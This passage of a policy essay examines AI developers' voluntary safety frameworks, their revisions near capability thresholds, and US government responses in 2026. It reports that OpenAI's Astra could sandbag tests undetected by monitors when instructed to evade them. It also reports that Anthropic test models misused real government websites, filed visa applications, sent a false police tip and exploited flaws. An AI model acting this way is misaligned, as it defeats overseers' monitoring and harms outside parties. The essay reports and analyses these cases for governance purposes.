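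More recent evidence shows that few companies have made a firm promise of this kind. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Under its framework, Meta offers authorities a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, but only "as appropriate". The institute found no commitment from Mistral. Anthropic's procedures mainly cover incident reports that the law requires.

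Z.ai made the firmest promise. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Z.ai had a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if safety tests showed that a model exceeded the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. But Z.ai has not published the framework that defines this threshold, so the public cannot tell when the policy would apply.

In August 2026, OpenAI told the White House about its plans to delay Astra, although two months earlier it had reported no written duty to tell anyone. This is a counterexample to the idea that voluntary promises predict much about a company's conduct. Anthropic, meanwhile, removed its own firm promise to notify the government. One case cannot establish a pattern, but a company's relations with officials and its fear of what they might do may matter more than the wording of its framework.

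Companies seem to have done somewhat better at keeping promises to inform each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. In February 2026, the forum announced that members had done so. It did not say which companies had shared what, so outsiders cannot verify this claim either.

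### What testing agreements have added

Some companies have also let governments test their models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that several companies had already agreed to let Britain's institute test their models before release. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not follow until May 2026.

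The agreements have given the government access and led to some fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed two security flaws that CAISI's testers found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Here the government warned the company, and CAISI needed no legal power because OpenAI had its own reasons to want a secure product.

Companies would face a much harder test if an institute's findings warranted delaying a profitable release. It is difficult to find a public case in which a company delayed one solely because of such findings. The public may not even learn whether a government tested a model unless the company chooses to answer, as in the argument over Gemini.

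Even so, two early signatories gave officials access to evidence from which they could learn things that no public report would have included. This was a real benefit of a voluntary promise, though not of a promise to warn the government.

### Could a broken promise be illegal?

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that a public promise has legal force even when no AI law supports it. US law bans deceptive practices in commerce, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices.

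The FTC has often used this power over privacy promises. Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC has also acted over claims about AI, bringing a case in 2024 against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as a "robot lawyer".

But the DoNotPay case was about what a product could do for its customers. A case against a developer for breaking a commitment on frontier AI safety is legally plausible, though the FTC does not appear to have ever brought one.

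The Gemini dispute shows why such a case would be difficult. The FTC would have to argue that Google's 2023 pledge misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, and probably few people chose a chatbot because of it. Google could answer that the pledge set no deadline and that the company did publish a report. A promise to notify a government would be even harder to enforce this way, because the FTC would first have to discover that the company had found a danger and not reported it. The FTC would have a much stronger case if a company advertised a safety test it had never run.

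State law can enforce these promises more directly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small compared with the revenue from a successful frontier model, and it could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks that commit them to less and are therefore harder to violate.

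Voluntary promises might matter more in a negligence suit. Wildeford explains that courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. If most developers routinely warned governments about dangerous models, one that didn't could look careless after a disaster. But so far, few developers have firmly promised to give such warnings, so a company that gave none could defend itself by pointing to its competitors.

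## What have developers done when their models neared their own thresholds?

A developer gives up little by having a safety framework while all its models are far below the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved past that stage since 2025. Each has announced that some of its models had reached a threshold, or that it could not rule this out. Each has also changed its rules, or started to rewrite them, while one of its models was close to a threshold.

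Companies usually present changes to their frameworks as improvements, so it helps to judge the changes by their effects. A change weakens a framework if some model would trigger a duty under the old text but only a lighter one, or none, under the new text. It is a clarification if it only settles wording that people could reasonably read in two ways. It counts as learning if the company tried the old rule, published what went wrong and made a change that follows from that experience. A change can count as learning and still weaken the framework, because learning concerns only the reason for the change. Timing also matters, because a company gains more from loosening a rule that is about to apply.

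### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if a model was going to reach the next danger level before the matching safeguards were ready. The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how that exception grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in the defense.

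The second version, in October 2024, had the much wider exception for careless rivals that Anthropic kept until 2026. This clearly weakened the policy, because careless competitors are much more common than bad actors about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund conclude that the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

Anthropic also used that version to correct problems from the policy's first year, which it had found by reviewing its own compliance and had made public. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do, and in one area the company had not designed its tests to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests to six months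 to avoid rushed and poorer testing. The company had learned from trying the old rule, but the change also weakened the policy, because a model could now improve for twice as long before anyone had to test it again.

Some changes made the policy stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added its higher threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons program.

Anthropic made a more awkward change on May 14, 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the measures meant to prevent theft of a model. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered, such as a very skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On May 22, it activated ASL-3 protections for the first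 time, for its model Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it lowered the standard just before the company had to meet it. Skilled insiders are very hard to stop, and Anthropic may have been right that it could not promise to stop them. The policy then in force also required Anthropic to notify the US government when a model needed ASL-3 protections. An official who read that those protections were in place would have had to check a footnote to learn that they no longer had to protect against a skilled employee with a grudge.

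### Two weeks in February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic was close to a threshold it called AI R&D-4. A model would reach it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explaining how the company had reduced those risks.

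On February 10, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like.

On February 24, Anthropic published Version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic replaced its two thresholds for automated research with a single one that keeps the higher threshold's definition, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model that could do everything an entry-level researcher does, but made overall progress only 50% faster, would have triggered the affirmative case under the old policy. It would not meet the new threshold. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong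 argument" about safety at that threshold, but it does not promise to do so alone.

The timing looks bad, though it does not prove bad faith. A full rewrite of the policy probably took much longer than two weeks, so the February 10 statement is unlikely to have prompted it. Anthropic had also begun some of the work before the policy required it. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report with the February 10 statement, so it was not hiding the issue. But it removed the requirement from its policy when it was least sure that the requirement did not apply.

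Anthropic also dropped the pause commitment in the same rewrite. It had described its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, and Version 3.0 no longer contains that language. Anthropic also turned a demanding security standard, designed to stop theft by hostile states, into a recommendation to the industry. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment and added a risk category, "high-stakes sabotage", for models that might manipulate how a company trains or uses their successors.

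### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

In its explanation of Version 3.0, Anthropic says it had originally hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act as well. The thresholds were thus meant to produce warnings that would prompt others to act, as danger notifications are.

Anthropic reports that this mostly failed because the test results were too ambiguous. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but it found that its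 own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others.

This explanation only partly supports the critics, because a government with binding authority would have received the same unclear results. But Anthropic also blames slow government action and a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety. It had assumed that officials would respond once a company warned of danger, and it says they largely did not.

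Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If it paused development to build safeguards and the others did not, it argues, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some safeguards may also be more than any single company can build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that the highest of its security levels, against the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

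According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This matters for notifications because a rule meant to reveal danger could give a misleading picture of it.

Suppose a company expects to lose 20 units of value if it ignores a real danger, and that declaring its model has reached the threshold would prevent this loss. If the required safeguards are almost ready and the company would lose only 2 units by declaring, it should declare whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. If declaring means a pause that would lose it 15 units, it should declare only above 75%. If an ambiguous result puts the chance at 50%, the company would declare in the first case and keep quiet in the second.

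The heavier duty makes a declaration more convincing, because officials know the company is at least 75% sure. But a company that stays silent could now be almost 75% sure, so its silence is less reassuring. A government that wants early warnings about uncertain dangers should therefore prefer to attach light duties to the warning and save heavy ones for later, when the evidence is better.

Anthropic's record fits this account. It adopted ASL-3 as a precaution when it could not rule out the danger, and it says it could implement those protections alone "at reasonable costs". It gave up its commitment to pause before reaching the levels where the cost would have been much higher.

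### Was the change an improvement?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on Version 3.0 and defended it in a long post. According to Williams and Freund's summary, Karnofsky calls the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new policy, stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and considers sufficient regulation unlikely. The word "implied" is disputed. Williams and Freund note that other people think the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and that the company did not correct those who took it as binding.

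Their own first reaction was rather negative. They argue that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They add that pausing would have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger serious, and could have prompted others to act. Releasing a model while calling its risk unacceptably high in a Risk Report would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

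Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy closely. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more information. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

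This is a reasonable defense of candor, but Anthropic had other choices. It could have dropped the pause and kept AI R&D-4 with its comparatively light duty to write a document. Williams and Freund suggest other modest promises, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, then by its own logic the company should push harder for regulation.

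In place of the promise it dropped, Anthropic gave the public the regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it will grade itself. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. Williams and Freund consider the reports and the roadmap valuable but point out that both rely largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

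Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. In Version 3.1, on April 2, 2026, it clarified that its new research threshold means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The original wording allowed both readings, and the one Anthropic chose is probably the higher bar, since progress depends on computing power as well as people. The company added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

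Version 3.2 (April 29) strengthened oversight by letting the trust that helps oversee Anthropic request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (May 26) revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" and refined the rules on extra reports about individual models. By July, Anthropic had issued Version 3.4. It had also weakened its 30-day rule for internal models by narrowing it.

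### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists both the exception and its conditions, but Fortune reports that the exception still drew criticism.

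The conditions are better than nothing, because a public announcement would in effect warn governments that OpenAI believed a rival had released a dangerous and poorly protected model. But if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still keep its promise to be more protective than the rival. The remaining protection would be OpenAI's own judgment that overall risk would not rise much.

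OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce publicly that the group has done this. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its August and September 2026 announcements about Astra, the first model to reach the top of OpenAI's scale.

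### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

If a model had Critical hacking ability, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it adopted the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

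OpenAI had not yet written an update to its safety framework when it announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to "evolve" the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 28, after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

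OpenAI halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls. As of August 18, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, including its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It later linked that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold does not fully explain it. The break-in, which outsiders had already discovered, may have slowed the company more than its own test results did.

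OpenAI can argue in two ways that it followed its rule. The first is that the halt applied to models that were Critical, and on August 7 Astra only might have been. The second is that the rule ends a halt as soon as the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it could do on the same day it discovered the danger. Both arguments are plausible, which shows how little the word "halt" guaranteed. OpenAI wrote the standard and decided when it had met it, without needing anyone's agreement.

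The company still gave up research time and computing power. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from the monitoring was a false alarm.

On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. The evidence for the rating was strong. In one test, while attacking 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers, Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. In another, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

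The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so attempts. OpenAI also set traps modeled on the Hugging Face break-in. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also block some legitimate work, a drawback that OpenAI accepted.

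OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. These results came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade, and OpenAI reports that Astra is better behaved overall than Sol. The finding still matters for every threshold of this kind, because if a future model did this uninstructed, a company could honestly report that its model had crossed no threshold and be wrong.

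Astra's release came 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning, but only two days after the formal Critical rating. If OpenAI had waited for a confirmed threshold before giving a warning, officials would have had two days to prepare instead of almost four weeks. The earlier warning was therefore more useful, even though it was less certain and the framework did not clearly require it.

### What the British tests confirmed

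Britain's AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates Critical. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1, 2026, that both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had built the network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only that April.

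Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50. The simulation had no security team trying to stop the model, and a setup error gave it a head start. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking.

These results support OpenAI's warning about Astra's abilities, because a government institute found the same jump from one generation to the next and, unlike a company, had no product to promote by exaggerating the danger. The institute turned off the safeguards for its tests, so the results do not show whether they were good enough for release, which is the question OpenAI's decision depended on.

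The public results on GPT-6 Astra also came about three months after its release, but they were still useful to people who could prepare. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. The Centre could give that advice without any power over OpenAI.

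### Thresholds that developers did declare

Developers have declared thresholds reached more often than a cynic would expect. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching High capability in biology, and in July it gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December OpenAI gave a similar warning about hacking. Scores on one type of hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for a newer model in November, and OpenAI had begun to plan as though every new model could reach High. The warning gave the public about two months' notice before OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking, in February 2026.

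Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. In April 2026, Version 3.1 of its framework added Tracked Capability Levels and tightened its security requirements. Competition evidently does not push every revision the same way.

The table applies the criteria to the main changes.

| Change | Effect | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: wider exception for careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards in more cases | Weakening |
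| Anthropic, October 2024: tests every six months instead of three | Longer gaps between tests | Learning and weakening |
| OpenAI, April 2025: clause about rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under stated conditions | Weakening, with limits |
| Anthropic, May 2025: skilled insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Narrower protection, eight days before it took effect | Weakening |
| Anthropic, February 2026: pause commitment dropped | No promise to stop if safeguards fall short | Weakening, partly based on learning |
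| Anthropic, February 2026: AI R&D-4 replaced | Higher threshold and no required affirmative case | Weakening, partly based on learning |
| Anthropic, April 2026: research threshold defined more precisely | One of two possible readings ruled out | Clarification |
| Google, April 2026: Tracked Capability Levels and stricter security | Earlier attention to danger and stronger protection | Strengthening |

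Companies that declared a threshold reached already had the required safeguards or could soon build them. Anthropic was able to implement ASL-3, and OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical only when it was also ready to call the model safe enough to release. No developer has yet announced that a model has crossed a threshold whose safeguards it does not know how to build. A government would most need a notification in that situation, but the developer would also have the strongest incentive to keep quiet or move the threshold.

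Anthropic and OpenAI now both want help with that problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the laboratories, combined with government measures that change their incentives, so that safety keeps pace with capability. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models since it stopped promising to pause. Because its policy did not require the pause, it is arguably a stronger signal of concern than one the old commitment would have required.

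## What did the US government do with the warnings it received in 2026?

Between April and October 2026, the US government learned about dangerous AI models and accidents involving them from the models' developers, another company and public reports. It responded with tests, meetings, an executive order, a forced shutdown, a secret framework and a reporting mandate. Congress passed no law in that time giving the government power over frontier models, so these responses are evidence against the view that warnings achieve nothing without such a law.

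### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners. It limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The partners could use their head start to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Two months earlier, Anthropic had removed its clause on notifying the government, so no written promise required this warning.

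Officials were badly placed to follow up on the warning because the government was in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon had announced that it would designate the company a "supply chain risk". A judge temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one of the Pentagon's two designations on March 26, but relations remained poor.

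The government checked the warning despite Trump's ban on Anthropic. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed an April 14 Politico report that CAISI was testing Mythos's hacking ability and that other officials were quietly working around the ban. Reuters could not immediately confirm the story. Staff on at least three congressional committees had also held or requested briefings. On April 17, Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, reported that Susie Wiles planned to meet Dario Amodei to discuss the model. Wiles had been receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026).

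None of this required any power over Anthropic, which had a voluntary testing partnership with CAISI. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by early May, the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for powerful models, 15 months after Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints.

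The warning also gave companies time to prepare. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, and that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

### The executive order of June 2

Trump at first delayed an order on advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). An earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The adviser David Sacks dropped his opposition after the White House cut the review period to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

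On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section on these reviews expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

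Most commentary was about that section, but the order also directed the government to strengthen its own defenses. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting military and civilian networks. It required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute patches. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

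The Brennan Center says the release of Mythos helped motivate the order. That makes it the best example from 2026 of an unenforceable warning changing what a government did, since officials could order all this preparation without delaying any model. The quality of the preparation is less certain, because the order relied heavily on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

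### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. The government knew both models were coming. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, for thousands of hours in total. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that broadly defeats a model's safeguards.

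Then another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The claim alarmed the administration, which tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, an official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. It faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic could not reliably separate its American users from the rest, so it shut both models down for everyone.

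Several reports identify the other company as Amazon. According to a Fortune account cited by IBTimes UK, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concerns to Bessent after Amazon researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted methods of attack. Amazon's motives are hard to judge. As a large investor in Anthropic, it has some reason to avoid raising a false alarm, but it also builds competing models and could benefit from one.

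The government has never fully explained the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, testified in July that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's answer. Both could be true if CAISI tested the models and somebody else decided what the results meant.

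Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said this jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. After reviewing a report it believed was behind the order, it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

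If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the new evidence was weak. But Anthropic had already warned repeatedly about Mythos's hacking ability, and the White House took those warnings seriously (Insurance Journal, 2026). A small flaw in the safeguards matters more if the model is very dangerous, so Anthropic's own warnings may have made officials quicker to act on Amazon's.

The stop was also meant to give the government time to harden its security systems. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until that was done, perhaps within a few weeks. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned on July 1. The timing fits this explanation, because the order's 30-day deadlines for federal networks fell on July 2. However, the government does not appear to have said publicly that its networks were ready. S&P Global describes the controls as only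 "partially reversed", but the Congressional Research Service says the department lifted them.

### The legal basis, and the doubts about it

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export license for something the general rules would otherwise let it share. US export rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to Kessler, such a letter does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application needs. Commerce could therefore act quickly and without any other department's agreement.

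Legally, the letter conflicts less than it seems to with the order that Trump had signed ten days earlier. The order's promise not to create a licensing system covers only powers that might come from its own section on frontier models. Elsewhere, the order preserves every authority that agencies already have by law, which would include export controls, so it was not a general assurance against licensing.

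Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the shutdown, argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to require licenses, because the order invoked no statute and the courts would have blocked the requirement. Export controls avoid this problem because they rest on statutes and regulations backed by civil and criminal penalties, but those laws concern foreign access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government really wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew that barring foreigners from using it would do that.

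The evidence on that point is mixed. The earlier request to pause the release supports Transformer's reading, because a pause would have affected Americans too. But some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service thought the controls were meant to keep Mythos from the Chinese government, which is an ordinary use of export law. No court has settled the question. Anthropic complied with the letter, and the two lawsuits the Congressional Research Service describes both concern the earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

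Export controls are also an unreliable way to stop a dangerous model. They shut Fable down only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the same letter and keep selling to Americans. The letter would also do little about a model that only American staff used inside the company, however dangerous it was.

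### The charge of retaliation

The Brennan Center and Transformer both raised the possibility that the government was punishing Anthropic. It and the company had been fighting for months, the letter gave no detailed reasons, and nobody had published a standard that Fable had failed. In August, a federal judge permanently blocked one of the Pentagon's designations and ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, including its freedom of speech. A month later, an appeals court upheld the other designation. Neither ruling concerned the export controls, but the first shows that the suspicion about the government's motives was plausible.

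Other facts point away from retaliation. Allies of the administration denied it. Officials asked for a pause before compelling one. They negotiated from the following Monday, when Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reported that talks were due. By June 18, according to IBTimes UK, citing Politico, Anthropic and the White House were drafting a way to score jailbreaks by how far they went, which abilities they unlocked and whether they had real effects. The government also soon made a similar demand of a company it was not feuding with.

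Outsiders can't choose between these explanations with any confidence, largely because of the secrecy. If there had been a public threshold and a written finding, they could have compared the decision with the evidence. Without them, a developer watching from outside could reasonably have concluded either that jailbreaks now endangered its business or that quarrels with the Pentagon did.

### OpenAI's turn

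The similar demand concerned GPT-5.6, OpenAI's new model, which was waiting for government approval by June 29, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). Conner, writing for Lawfare, also calls the result licensing in practice and says OpenAI limited the initial release at the government's request. OpenAI later made the model more widely available, but there seems to be no public account of what officials tested or what satisfied them.

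In early June, the administration asked a developer to hold back a model, and the developer refused. Later that month, it asked another developer to do the same, and that one agreed. The export controls came between the two requests. The cases aren't directly comparable because the companies and models differed, but Kessler openly connected the controls to developers' cooperation. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

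In early August, officials showed the leading AI developers a written framework for that process, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The companies had already sent back changes to a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they could read the final framework at the meeting but could not scan or photograph it, so they later had to rely on memory.

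Axios' sources said the framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly, even though the recent breaches had shown the need for one. They also did not know which models were covered, who would review them or how to approach the government. One source summed up the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". A company that wanted to notify the government of a danger would have struggled to find out whether it was required to.

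OpenAI notified officials about Astra that same week. This was the clearest danger notification of the year because it concerned an unreleased model and was based on the company's own tests. The government took no public step to block or delay Astra and has not said what it did with the information. OpenAI's own rules could explain the delay, but the company might also have remembered what happened to Fable.

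### The visa applications and the October mandate

In late September, Anthropic discovered that its models had been using real websites during tests. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department site and used that instead (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It submitted 20 incomplete applications for temporary visas, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems.

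Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a false tip about a murder. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that other models exploited basic software flaws to run commands and got around restrictions on public data. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and it restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

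Accounts of when Anthropic told the government give different dates but don't contradict each other. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said Anthropic contacted the department on Thursday, October 8. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said Anthropic contacted it on October 9. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, but gives no dates. The simplest reading is that Anthropic told the State Department a day before it told the task force. Either way, officials learned of the problem one to three weeks after Anthropic found it and about five months after the first application.

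The task force replied publicly on October 9. It called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and said that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It added that this was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delay. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

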